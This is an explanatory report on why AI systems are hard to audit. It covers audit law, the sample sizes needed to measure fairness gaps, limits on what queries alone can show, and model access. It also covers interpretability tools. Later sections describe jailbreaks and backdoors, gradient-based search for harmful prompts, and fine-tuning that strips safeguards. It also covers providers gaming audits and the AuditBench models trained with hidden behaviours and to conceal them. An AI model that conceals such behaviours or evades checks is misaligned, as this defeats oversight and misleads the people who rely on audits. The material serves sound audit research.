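# Technical obstacles to auditing AI systems: opaque models, changing behaviour and biased data

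## What an AI audit is and what audit methods assume

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against a claim, a standard or a law. The claim may be a company's own, for example that its hiring software treats men and women alike. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, take two conditions from older kinds of auditing: the examiner must be independent, and the verdict must rest on evidence. They use "auditability" for the features that make such an audit possible, such as traceable data and accessible logs. Many AI systems lack those features, often for technical reasons.

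*AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) gives an invented example of an audit. A regional insurer sets its premiums with an AI system and advertises "the fairest rates possible". Customers complain about high prices. An auditor writes a set of test applications and finds that the system consistently quotes higher rates to people in certain parts of town. The insurer has also given the auditor access to its systems and development practices, and the auditor traces the higher rates to old data, from a time when those districts had unusually many young drivers and so more reported accidents. The auditor draws up a remedy, and later audits check that the insurer carries it out.

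Developers constantly test their own models, and many of their tests resemble an auditor's, but an audit differs in who does the judging. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, prefers to call a product team's examination of its own product "evaluation" or "assurance". A company's internal audit unit can judge the product better than the product team if it has real power and independence, though Verma and colleagues note that outsiders give internal audits little credit, partly because companies rarely share the results. External auditors include specialist firms, regulators, academics, journalists and campaign groups. Some work for the company, which wants to find faults before its customers do. Others work for a regulator or the public, and may have no cooperation from the company. In every case, the audit only produces information that somebody else has to act on.

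An audit can come before or after deployment (when people start to use the system). Early audits suit rare and dangerous failures, which nobody wants to discover in live use, but an external auditor needs an invitation or a legal right to take part in one. Later audits examine what the system has done. They also catch problems that earlier tests did not cover, because users find new purposes for a system and change their behaviour in response to it, as Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*. However, a fault may have harmed people by the time a later audit finds it, and the company then has to repair a running system quickly, usually without time to retrain the whole model.

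### Laws that require or prepare audits

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including systems used in hiring, education and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, these rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the original Annex III date as 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, citing delays in technical standards and national arrangements for assessment. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 43*, which predates the 2026 amendments, providers of most Annex III systems verify their own conformity with no outside body. Biometric systems, such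 as face recognition, need a notified body (an independent assessor designated by a member state) if the provider has not fully applied the official standards. A provider's check of its own product is an evaluation in Diakopoulos's sense. Under the 2026 regulation, however, the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, may appoint independent auditors to help it monitor the systems it supervises.

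In the United States, the states were the first to regulate frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models. California's and New York's laws rely mainly on developers' own disclosures, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains. Illinois went further on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed what Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first state mandate for independent audits of such models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers with annual revenues above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets "all materials reasonably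 necessary", though the developer may insist on review at its own premises and restrict note-taking. The audit covers the developer's compliance with the Act, including the safety framework the developer wrote itself. The Act does not expressly require the auditor to test a model.

A California law creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and, from that date, bars unregistered people from conducting the audits it covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A companion law, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to take steps towards selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations", under a framework that a California State Senate press release calls voluntary. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing for auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party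 audits*. New York City already has a narrower law, Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

### What financial and software auditors take for granted

The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for these laws, expects AI auditors to work like accounting firms. The comparison is natural because company audits have a long legal history. Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844, for example, required directors to give investors audited accounts.

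A financial audit usually covers a closed period, often a year. The company hands over its financial statements and the ledger behind them. The auditor cannot check every entry, so they sample transactions and trace each one to a document such as an invoice, a contract or a bank's confirmation of a balance. The auditor also tests internal controls, for instance whether a single employee can both approve and send a payment, because strong controls make the unsampled entries more credible. The auditor then signs an opinion on whether the statements give a fair picture.

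A software auditor starts from source code, the instructions that programmers wrote. The auditor first records which version is being audited, often by saving a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a file. The auditor then reads the important parts of the code, runs tests, and checks the log of who changed what and when. If a payroll program miscalculates overtime, the auditor can point to the faulty line.

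Both methods assume that the auditor can understand the object by inspecting it, as a trained reader can understand a ledger entry or a line of code. This assumption fails for modern AI models, which are opaque even to an auditor who holds the complete file, because the file consists of numbers that nobody wrote and nobody can simply read.

Audit methods also assume that the object stays the same until the next audit. This holds for last year's closed accounts and for a program whose hash has not changed, since its instructions are the same. But a provider, the organisation that trains or serves a model, can alter the model the day after the audit, and some systems keep changing during use. An audit result is therefore valid only for a limited time, and often nobody knows how long. Article 43 partly addresses this by requiring a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but it exempts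 changes to a learning system that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment.

Finally, auditors assume that the records they use are reliable. A bank's confirmation is useful because the bank has no reason to favour the company. An AI auditor often has to judge a system by historical data, and biased data can make a bad system look good. Suppose a lender's staff used to refuse creditworthy applicants from one district. The lender has no record of those people repaying a loan, and a model that keeps refusing them will appear accurate. Other records are missing or secret. Verma and colleagues report that developers often regard documenting their data as slow and optional work, and Vadlamani and colleagues find that competition is making companies more secretive about data and model design.

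### How a provider trains and serves a model

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A very small one might score loan applicants like this:

score = w₁ × income + w₂ × debt

Training sets the values of w₁ and w₂. The developer starts with arbitrary values and runs the formula on a past applicant whose repayment record is known. A second formula, the loss L, measures how far the score was from the right answer. The training program then works out, for each weight, how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly (the slope ∂L/∂w) and moves the weight a small step the other way:

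new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size. If a weight is 0.50, the slope is 2 and η is 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. The program repeats this over many examples until the loss stops falling.

An auditor could read the finished two-weight model and see, for example, that a negative w₂ means debt lowers the score. Large models are neural networks, which feed the results of many such sums into further layers of sums, with a simple nonlinear step between layers, such as replacing every negative value with zero. A large language model, the kind used in chatbots, can have many billions of weights. The developer first trains it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Further training on examples of good and bad answers then shapes how it responds to users.

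In ordinary source code, a programmer might write "refuse if income is below 20,000", and an auditor can find that line and question it. A neural network may follow much the same rule, but the rule is spread over a great many weights. Each weight also affects other answers, and its effect depends on the values of the rest. The network's source code mostly describes how to train it and how to calculate its outputs. The same training code would produce a different model if run on different data, so an auditor cannot tell from the code alone whom the model will refuse.

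An organisation that uses a model to make or support decisions, called a deployer, often rents the model through an API (application programming interface) and never holds its weights. The deployer's software sends the provider the name of a model and some input over the internet, such as a CV and an instruction to grade it. The provider's computers run the model and send back the output. The provider chooses which weights run under that name, and it may add instructions or filters that the deployer never sees.

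Responsibility for one decision can thus lie with two organisations, and an audit of only one may miss the cause. In a second invented case from Farley and Lansang, a news site buys an AI tool that adds interactive features to its articles, and the tool attaches a poll on how a woman died to the story of her death. The provider knew that its tool used controversial polls to raise engagement. It had banned some words, but it never retested the tool and told the editors nothing. The case closely resembles a real one from October 2023, when a Microsoft-generated poll beside a *Guardian* report asked readers to guess the cause of a woman's death.

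### Three kinds of access

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, which is roughly what anyone with an API account can do. White-box access lets the auditor also inspect and modify the model's weights and its internal activations, which are the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the provider made the system and how people use it: training data, code, documentation and internal test results. Usage varies a little. Diakopoulos, for example, counts source code as white-box. An auditor may have one kind of access without another. For example, anyone can download the weights of some models whose training data remains secret.

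The insurer's auditor needed only black-box access to show that customers in some districts paid more. To explain why, the auditor needed outside-the-box access to the outdated accident data. With white-box access, an auditor can answer other questions, such as whether a little further training would remove a model's safeguards, an example from Diakopoulos. How much access a sound audit requires is disputed.

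In practice access follows the auditor's position. Vadlamani and colleagues set out the usual pattern, with "grey-box" as their term for partial access under the provider's conditions:

| Auditor | Usual access | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| Company's internal team | White-box | Examines training data and process, attacks the model to find weaknesses |
| Trusted outside firm | Grey-box | Reviews documents and test methods, runs controlled tests |
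| Regulator | Grey-box or white-box | Checks legal compliance, reviews documents and logs |
| Academics and civil society | Black-box | Probe the public system for bias or unsafe answers |
| Users | Black-box | Report failures met in everyday use |

The most independent auditors in the table see the least.

### A simple measure of unequal treatment

Many audits for discrimination come down to comparing two percentages. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups in the share of people who get the favourable decision:

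gap = P(favourable decision | group A) − P(favourable decision | group B)

P(… | group A) is the proportion of group A's members for whom the condition holds. Suppose a bank's model approves 120 of 200 applicants from group A and 135 of 300 from group B. The approval rates are 60% and 45%, so the gap is 0.15, or 15 percentage points. A gap of zero means the model approves both groups at the same rate. An auditor seldom sees every decision, so they estimate the gap from an audit set, which is the set of inputs they use to test the system.

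Black-box auditors often use this measure because it requires no knowledge of the model's insides. It ignores whether applicants would have repaid, so a gap may reflect real differences in their finances, and a lender could approve the wrong people in both groups and still show no gap. Other measures take outcomes into account, but they can contradict each other. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compared false positives, people rated high-risk who did not reoffend, and found the tool biased against Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool was calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. The two sides were applying different standards to the same data, and an auditor could not have determined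 which standard to use by testing COMPAS further.

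## What can be learned from queries alone

A black-box audit resembles an opinion poll. The auditor cannot try every input the system will receive, so they test a sample and infer how the system handles the rest. They can use statistics to work out how far off the estimate may be, and how large a sample they need to catch a problem of a given size.

### Estimating a gap from a sample

The auditor first decides which people the audit covers. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023) call this the target population in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*. For a lender, it could be everyone who applies for a loan in the area it serves. The auditor then draws the audit set at random from that population, usually sampling each group separately so that the set includes more than a handful of people from a minority. If the auditor cannot reach some applicants, the result holds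 only for the kind of people the auditor could reach.

Next, the auditor sends each person's details to the model, records the decisions, and calculates the demographic parity gap between the groups' approval rates. A different random sample would have given a slightly different gap. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation:

standard error = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

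Here p₁ and p₂ are the approval rates of the two groups, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people queried in each. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error. If many auditors repeated the audit with fresh samples, about 95% of their estimates would fall within that margin of the true gap.

Suppose the auditor has 400 queries, splits them evenly between two groups, and finds approval rates near 50%. The standard error of the gap is √(0.25/200 + 0.25/200) = 0.05, so the margin of error is about 10 points. A measured gap of 8 points would be compatible with no gap or with a gap of 18 points. The bank in the earlier example had a gap of 15 points between groups of 200 and 300 people. If those 500 people are a random sample of its applicants, the standard error is 0.045, and the true gap probably lies between 6 and 24 points. The auditor can be fairly sure that a gap exists, but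 not whether it is modest or severe. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many queries.

An audit that finds no significant gap may simply have been too small. Its power is the probability that it detects a gap of a given size if that gap exists. For two groups of equal size, the formula that Singh and colleagues give comes down to:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

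The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, and d is the gap the auditor wants to detect. With approval rates near 50% and a gap of 5 points, the audit needs 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 people per group. An audit with only 200 per group would detect the same gap about 17% of the time, so a provider that wants a clean report has a reason to prefer small audits. If the law or the auditor tolerates some gap, the audit needs more people, because d is then the difference between the true gap and the tolerated one. Showing that a 5-point gap exceeds a tolerance of 2 points takes about 4,360 people per group.

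Singh and colleagues recommend dividing queries between groups in proportion to how much the answers vary within each group, so an even split is not always best. Answers vary most when the approval rate is near 50%. Measures that take outcomes into account require more people. In their example of a model that predicts incomes, comparing true positive rates (the share of people with high incomes whom the model correctly identifies) took about 1.6 times as many people as comparing approval rates.

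### Small and intersecting groups

Discrimination can affect people who share several characteristics, such as older women from one ethnic minority, even when the figures for women, older people and the minority each look acceptable. Checking for this splits the audit set into small groups. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 groups, so an audit set of 4,000 people has an average of 100 in each. Comparing one group with everyone else again gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, despite the tenfold increase in queries. With 40 tests at the 5% level, the auditor should expect about two false alarms from a model that treats everyone alike. Correcting for this requires stronger evidence from every group.

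Many auditors ignore sampling error and apply a fixed threshold. A common threshold is the "four-fifths rule" of US employment regulators, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Suppose a model selects half of all applicants but only three of the ten in a small group. The model clearly fails the rule, yet one that selected people by coin toss would pick three or fewer of the ten about 17% of the time.

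*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the threshold with a test that adapts to the size of the group. For large groups, the test uses essentially the margin of error above. That formula is unreliable for very small groups. If a model approves all five members of a group, for example, p(1 − p) is zero, and the formula treats the group's approval rate as known exactly. So when any of the relevant counts is below 30, the test switches to a Bayesian method. This method starts with every combination of rates equally plausible, updates those plausibilities with the observed decisions, draws many plausible values of the true gap, and takes the middle 95% of them. If zero lies outside that range, the auditor has evidence of unequal treatment.

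They also calculated how group size limits what the test can detect. If a model refuses half of all applicants, a group of ten needs at least nine refusals before the test detects a disadvantage. If it refuses 90%, the group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused. Even with equal treatment, 35 refusals in a row would happen about one time in 40 (0.9³⁵ ≈ 0.025). In a smaller group, the test could not detect a disadvantage even if the model refused everyone.

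*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) builds on this test with a score called significant excess, which is the distance from zero to the nearest end of the confidence interval. The bank's 15-point gap, with an interval from 6 to 24, would score 6 points. If the interval contains zero, the score is zero. For a small group, a score of zero leaves the question unresolved, because the group may face a large disadvantage that the sample is too small to confirm.

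### Failures that never appear in the sample

Some audits look for rare failures, such as a chatbot that explains how to make a poison. One observed failure proves that the system can fail. A run without failures proves much less. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent queries is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run is the one that makes this chance 5%:

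(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, an auditor who sends 3,000 queries without seeing a failure can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a service that answers ten million requests a day could still fail 10,000 times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million queries without a failure. If the failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, an auditor who sends only 1,000 queries has a 37% chance of seeing no failures.

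The bound also depends on how the auditor chose the queries. It covers only inputs like those tested, so 3,000 ordinary questions in English set no limit on how often the model fails in Portuguese or when somebody is deliberately trying to make it fail. The queries must also be independent. If the auditor writes 30 questions and rephrases each of them 100 times, the model may handle every version of a question in the same way, and the 3,000 queries may provide little more information than 30 would.

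### Why language models are harder

An auditor of a lending model can in principle draw a sample from a list of applicants. No such list exists for a chatbot, because users can type anything, and usually only the provider has a record of what they typed. Many auditors therefore write test sentences from templates. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Audit Me If You Can* that templates allow controlled comparisons, but argue that they represent real use poorly. A margin of error calculated from template sentences applies to other sentences from the same templates, not to what users type.

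Language models also answer partly at random. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and most services then pick one at random according to those probabilities. The same CV may therefore pass today and fail tomorrow, although nobody has changed the model. If the auditor submits each CV once, the estimate of the average gap between groups remains unbiased and the standard error above still applies, but the randomness undermines comparisons of single cases. Suppose an auditor submits a CV twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and the model gives it a 50% chance of passing whatever the name. The two answers will differ half the time. The auditor can submit the CV repeatedly to establish its true chance of passing, but those queries provide no information about other CVs.

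A deployer might ask a model to "grade this CV" or ask whether it would interview the person, and the two instructions can produce different gaps between groups. An auditor who tests 2,000 CVs under one instruction therefore can't tell whether the result would hold under another. If the model replies in free text, someone also has to decide which replies count as favourable, and mistakes in those decisions affect the measured gap.

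### The limit on clever querying

Random sampling takes many queries, but choosing them more cleverly could reduce the number. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) was the first theoretical study of how much this could save. It distinguishes two goals. One is an accurate estimate of the gap in the current model. The other, called manipulation-proofness, is an estimate that stays accurate even if the provider later swaps the model for another that gives the same answers on the audit set. The second goal can require far more queries. In one of the paper's examples, a few random queries estimate the gap to within 25 points, with 90% confidence, however large the population is. A manipulation-proof estimate of the same accuracy requires querying more than half the population.

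Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that for very flexible models no query strategy achieves the second goal better than random sampling. They assume a finite set of inputs, a yes-or-no decision, two groups, and an auditor who knows which group each input belongs to. The provider answers honestly during the audit and may then switch to any other model of the declared type. The new model must give the same answers on the audit set, because the auditor could repeat those queries and notice a change. The result depends on the declared type being flexible enough to produce every possible pattern of decisions.

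Under these conditions, the answer on one input carries no information about any other input. The provider could approve every unqueried member of group A and refuse every unqueried member of group B, or do the opposite, and the audit set would look the same. The difference between those two extremes is the range in which the gap may end up:

range = 2 − (share of group A queried + share of group B queried)

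The gap can run from −1 to +1, so a range of 2 means that the auditor knows nothing about it. If the auditor queries 500 of the 5,000 people in each group, the range is 2 − (0.1 + 0.1) = 1.8. The formula depends only on how many people are queried in each group, so a random sample of the same size from each group does as well as any other selection. An auditor who does not know what type of model the provider uses has to allow for every pattern of decisions, so the same formula applies.

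Real models cannot produce every possible pattern, but Godinot and colleagues proved a similar result for models that can fit any labels on a limited set of examples and still predict well elsewhere. Many large neural networks can do this. They also tested four families of simpler models on three datasets, with audit sets covering 10% of the data. More flexible models had a wider range, which came close to the maximum of 2 on two of the datasets. On the two larger datasets, the settings that gave the best predictions were mostly easy to audit, so an honest provider would often choose an auditable model anyway. However, a provider that deliberately chose the least auditable setting usually lost less than 1% in accuracy.

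Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, also show how large an audit would have to be. They count the refusals in the favoured group and the approvals in the other, which are the decisions a provider could reverse to widen the gap. If there are N of these and the auditor can check B people, the provider can widen the gap by at least (N − B) divided by the size of the larger group. For two groups of 1,000 with 500 approvals each, the gap is zero and N is 1,000. If an auditor checks 200 people, however well they are chosen, the provider can still create a gap of 80 percentage points. This result again assumes that the provider can choose any model as its next one. The gap widened by less when the researchers restricted the provider to logistic regression or a neural network.

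Ordinary estimates are still useful despite these results, because 1,570 people per group are enough to detect a 5-point gap in the model that answered the queries. But the results do mean that queries alone cannot certify the next model, so Godinot and colleagues want regulators to have either more than black-box access or certificates that the provider must supply.

There is also a limit for providers that never switch. It depends on the VC dimension of a type of model, which is the largest number of inputs that such models can label in every possible way. Yan and Zhang proved that an auditor who needs an estimate accurate to within ε must make on the order of 1/ε² queries or as many as the VC dimension, whichever is smaller. The proof applies when ε is 2.5 points or less and the VC dimension is at least 1,600. With fewer queries, the estimate misses by more than ε at least one time in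 eight for some population and some model. Random sampling needs about 1/ε² queries, so for very flexible models no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

An auditor who knows the form of a simple model can learn its whole rule with far fewer queries. Suppose the auditor knows that a lender adds up 20 weighted features and approves everyone above a cut-off. The auditor can vary one feature at a time and find the point where the decision flips, halving the interval with each query. At about 25 queries per feature, some 500 queries reveal the whole rule, and the auditor can then calculate the gap between groups for any number of people without further queries. Random sampling, which makes no use of the rule's form, would need about 19,000 people per group to estimate the gap to within one percentage point.

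### Choosing each query from earlier answers

Hartmann and colleagues apply the same idea to language models, whose form is far too complex to recover in this way. Their method, BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor), works with models that return a score, such as how toxic a comment is. For texts from each group, it measures the model's AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The gap is the difference in AUC between two groups.

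The auditor starts with a large pool of texts that people have already labelled, and proceeds as follows:

1. Query the audited model on a small random sample that includes both groups.
2. Train two copies of BERT, a small and fairly old language model, to imitate the audited model. Both must reproduce all the scores seen so far, within a tolerance. Subject to that, training pushes one copy towards the largest possible gap and the other towards the smallest.
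3. Take the two copies' gaps as the ends of an interval and the midpoint as the estimate. Stop if the interval is narrow enough.
4. Otherwise, find the unqueried texts on which the two copies disagree most, query the audited model on those, and return to step 2.

The auditor skips texts on which both copies agree, because querying them would hardly narrow the interval. The auditor also favours kinds of text that earlier queries have rarely covered, to keep the sample balanced.

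The researchers tested BAFA on two systems, with about 50,000 texts for each. One was a hate-speech classifier that they had trained to be biased, with a gap of about 0.14. The other was OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4.1-mini, which had to infer people's occupations from short biographies and showed gaps of 0.02 to 0.045 between men and women. The table gives the number of queries after which the average error over 20 runs fell below a target.

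| Audited system | Target error | BAFA | Stratified random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech classifier | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate-speech classifier | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The reduction ranges from a factor of 41 to 1.4. The last row means little, because an auditor who reported no gap would also have been within 0.05 of the truth. On GPT-4.1-mini, BAFA did worse than random sampling for roughly the first 100 queries. BAFA also needs considerable computing power, because the auditor retrains the BERT models in every round.

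The 41-fold saving doesn't contradict the theorems, because those are worst-case results that cover even models whose answers on one input are unrelated to their answers on any other. A model trained on real text tends to give similar comments similar scores. BAFA exploits this regularity through the BERT copies, which apply what they learned from queried texts to unqueried ones. One experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers kept the BERT copies but chose the texts by stratified random sampling, they needed 457 queries on the hate-speech classifier and 512 on GPT-4.1-mini to reach an error of 0.02. Most of the saving on both systems therefore came from the BERT copies. BAFA's method of choosing queries reduced the number by a further factor of 3.2 on the classifier and 1.5 on GPT-4.1-mini.

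BAFA also reduces the number of queries needed to estimate the current model to within a given error, while Godinot and colleagues' theorem concerns every model that the provider could switch to. BAFA's interval is probably not a manipulation-proof guarantee, even though its ends come from two models that fit all the answers so far. BERT is flexible, so there are probably versions of it that training did not find, which fit the same answers with a much larger or smaller gap.

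The intervals were unreliable where the imitation was poor. On the hate-speech classifier, itself a relative of BERT, they contained the true gap at least 95% of the time. On GPT-4.1-mini they contained it only 33% to 37% of the time, depending on the version of BAFA, although they missed by only about 0.01 on average. Hartmann and colleagues therefore advise against treating the intervals as a guarantee when the imitating model differs in design from the audited one. This is a serious restriction for outside auditors, who often do not know the audited model's design. The experimenters could tell when the error had fallen below 0.02 because they had the scores for the whole pool, whereas an outside auditor would have to decide when to stop using only the interval.

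More recent theory supports the same conclusion. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes an auditor that learns how a model's decisions compare across groups without reconstructing the rest of the model. The paper proves upper and lower limits on the number of queries this auditor needs, and the lower limit rises with the complexity of the type of model under audit. To save queries, an auditor therefore has to assume something about the model, and may be unable to check that assumption from outside. One precaution is to reserve some queries for a plain random sample, whose margin of error holds for any type of model. For a demographic parity gap with 200 people per group, that margin is again about 10 percentage points.

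## What access to the model's internals and records adds

An auditor who can only query a model can learn how often it does something, but not why. Researchers disagree about how much more access an audit needs, and providers and auditors give different accounts of how much access auditors get.

### Is black-box access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that querying a model is not enough for a rigorous audit. A model accepts so many inputs that the auditor has to guess which ones matter, and the result depends on those guesses. Ordinary test sets have missed jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that switch a model to different behaviour). A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

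Black-box auditors cannot test the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter that blocks its answer. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the filter, so only the model's own refusals would remain. Black-box results also don't help much with repairs, because training the model on the failures that the auditor found may not remove their cause.

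Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, conclude that every auditor should have at least black-box access. This access lets the auditor test the actual system, so nobody can dispute that the observed behaviour belongs to it. Biased training data, by contrast, shows how a model might have become biased, but not that it is. The same black-box test works for any architecture and remains usable when the provider changes its training method. Black-box audits also cost less than other audits, expose no trade secrets, and can cover situations that have not yet arisen.

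Cen and Alur accept that a black-box audit, which relies on queries alone, cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. They propose treating the audit as a hypothesis test to decide how much more access an auditor needs. The starting hypothesis, for example that a lender treats two groups alike, works like a legal presumption, so whoever disputes it carries the burden of proof. Once a regulator has set the size of gap that matters and the tolerable rates of false alarms and missed violations, statisticians can work out what evidence the test requires. If queries cannot supply that evidence, the auditor has grounds to ask for more access.

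Both papers therefore support giving some auditors more than query access. They differ mainly over how much work a thorough audit takes. Cen and Alur think that access to the whole development process is often unnecessary, because auditors can't tailor an audit to each system and still cover many systems. This is a good argument when a city has to check hundreds of hiring tools, but it is weaker for frontier models, because there are few of them and one missed failure could do great harm.

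### What fuller access allows

Even slightly more access can save an auditor many queries. Some providers return log probabilities along with the text. The log probability of a token is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives it, so −0.69 means a chance of about 50%. The previous section described a CV that passes half the time. Estimating that chance to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 repeated queries with black-box access, but only one with log probabilities, provided that the model answers "yes" or "no" straight away.

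An auditor with the weights can search for failures directly. Instead of adjusting the weights, as training does, the auditor chooses a harmful output and calculates how its likelihood H would change if the input x changed slightly:

new x = old x + η × ∂H/∂x

Repeating this step gradually moves an image towards one that makes the model fail. Text is harder because a word, unlike a pixel value, can't be changed by a tiny amount, so the usual methods use the slopes to pick promising token swaps and then test them. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that a human tester would be unlikely to think of. Attackers without the weights have to estimate the slopes from many queries, or develop an attack on an open model and hope that it also works on the target. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed on open models.

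Gradient search complements random sampling because it can quickly find a dangerous prompt that sampling may miss. It does not measure how often users will encounter the failure.

The auditor can also alter the model's activations instead of its input. Some failures are easier to trigger this way, and the auditor can be more confident in a model that withstands such changes. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. Researchers have almost entirely removed language models' safeguards by fine-tuning them on a small number of harmful examples. An auditor can do the same to learn what a model could do if someone stole it or the provider let customers fine-tune it.

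Internal access may even provide evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tell conservative and liberal users what each group wants to hear. With queries alone, an auditor's only evidence against this is a collection of cases in which the chatbot did not do it. With white-box access, the auditor can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably does not represent the user's politics and so cannot adapt to them. This inference depends on the quality of the classifier, however, because a better one might have found the information.

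Outside-the-box access gives auditors information that they cannot recover from the model's weights. The developer's own code can save them weeks of setting up a fine-tuning test. Internal test results show which risks the developer has already examined, so auditors can test others. Records of who rated the model's answers during training may point to a bias, and documents show whether the developer knew of a fault and how it responded.

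Providers object that auditors could leak their models. Casper and colleagues describe several precautions:

- A special API can run the auditor's white-box tests on the provider's computers without handing over the weights. The auditor might first develop the tests on a mock model. Designing such an API is difficult, because someone who sees enough internal numbers may be able to reconstruct the weights from them.
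- Auditors can work in a secure room at the provider's premises, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear sites.
- Contracts and laws can bind auditors to secrecy, as they do in finance.

Cryptographic proofs, which later parts of this account cover, could avoid some disclosures altogether.

### How the main tools work

A post-hoc explanation lists the inputs that supposedly mattered most to a decision the model has already made. A common black-box method changes an applicant's details, sends each altered version to the model and measures how far the score moves. If a higher income raises the score by 30 points and a new postcode raises it by 2, the tool reports income as the main reason. With white-box access, the auditor can also use the slope of the score with respect to each input.

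Such explanations can misstate a model's reasons. The altered applicants may be unlike anyone in the training data, such as a person with a very high income whose other details are typical of a poor person, so the model's answers about them may not reflect how it treats real people. Casper and colleagues report that many of these methods fail to identify which inputs cause a decision, and that a dishonest provider can exploit them to make a harmful decision look innocent. Asking a language model for its reasons is no more reliable, because its written justification tends not to match the process that produced the answer.

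For each token in a text, every layer of a large language model produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Four interpretability tools turn these activations into something an auditor can use.

**Sparse autoencoders.** A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which rewrites the list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

activations ≈ f₁ × pattern₁ + f₂ × pattern₂ + …

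Its training favours accurate sums that use few patterns, so almost all the f values are zero for any one token. Researchers label each pattern by looking at the texts in which it is active, so the labels are interpretations and may be wrong. The auditor puts in activations and gets back a short list of these labels, such as "AI regulation".

**Logit lens.** A language model's final step converts the last layer's activations into a probability for each possible next token. The logit lens applies that step to an earlier layer's activations to show which tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. These may include a word that later layers suppress.

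To make a steering vector, the auditor runs the model on contrasting pairs of prompts, for example with honest and dishonest answers, and subtracts one set of activations from the other. The auditor then adds the vector to the activations during a new conversation, which should push the model towards honesty, and reads the altered reply.

An **activation oracle** is a language model trained to describe another model's activations. The auditor supplies the activations and a plain-English question, and receives a plain-English answer that may be fluent but wrong.

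An auditor can also delegate the work to an investigator agent, an AI model given tools and told to find out how another model behaves. The agent writes prompts, reads the replies, decides what to try next, and reports its hypotheses. Agents can repeat the same investigation thousands of times, so researchers can use them to compare the other tools.

### A test on planted behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *AuditBench*. They needed models whose faults they already knew, so they planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One version flatters every user, another favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and a third gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic.

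The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had behaved that way. Many of the resulting models admitted the behaviour when asked, which would have made the audit too easy. The researchers therefore collected prompts that drew out admissions, had another model rewrite the replies to remove them, and trained the models on the rewritten replies. In the lighter version of this training, the models only imitated those replies, while in the heavier version, called KTO, they also learned to avoid the original admissions. The 14 behaviours, two ways of planting and two versions of the secrecy training gave 56 models.

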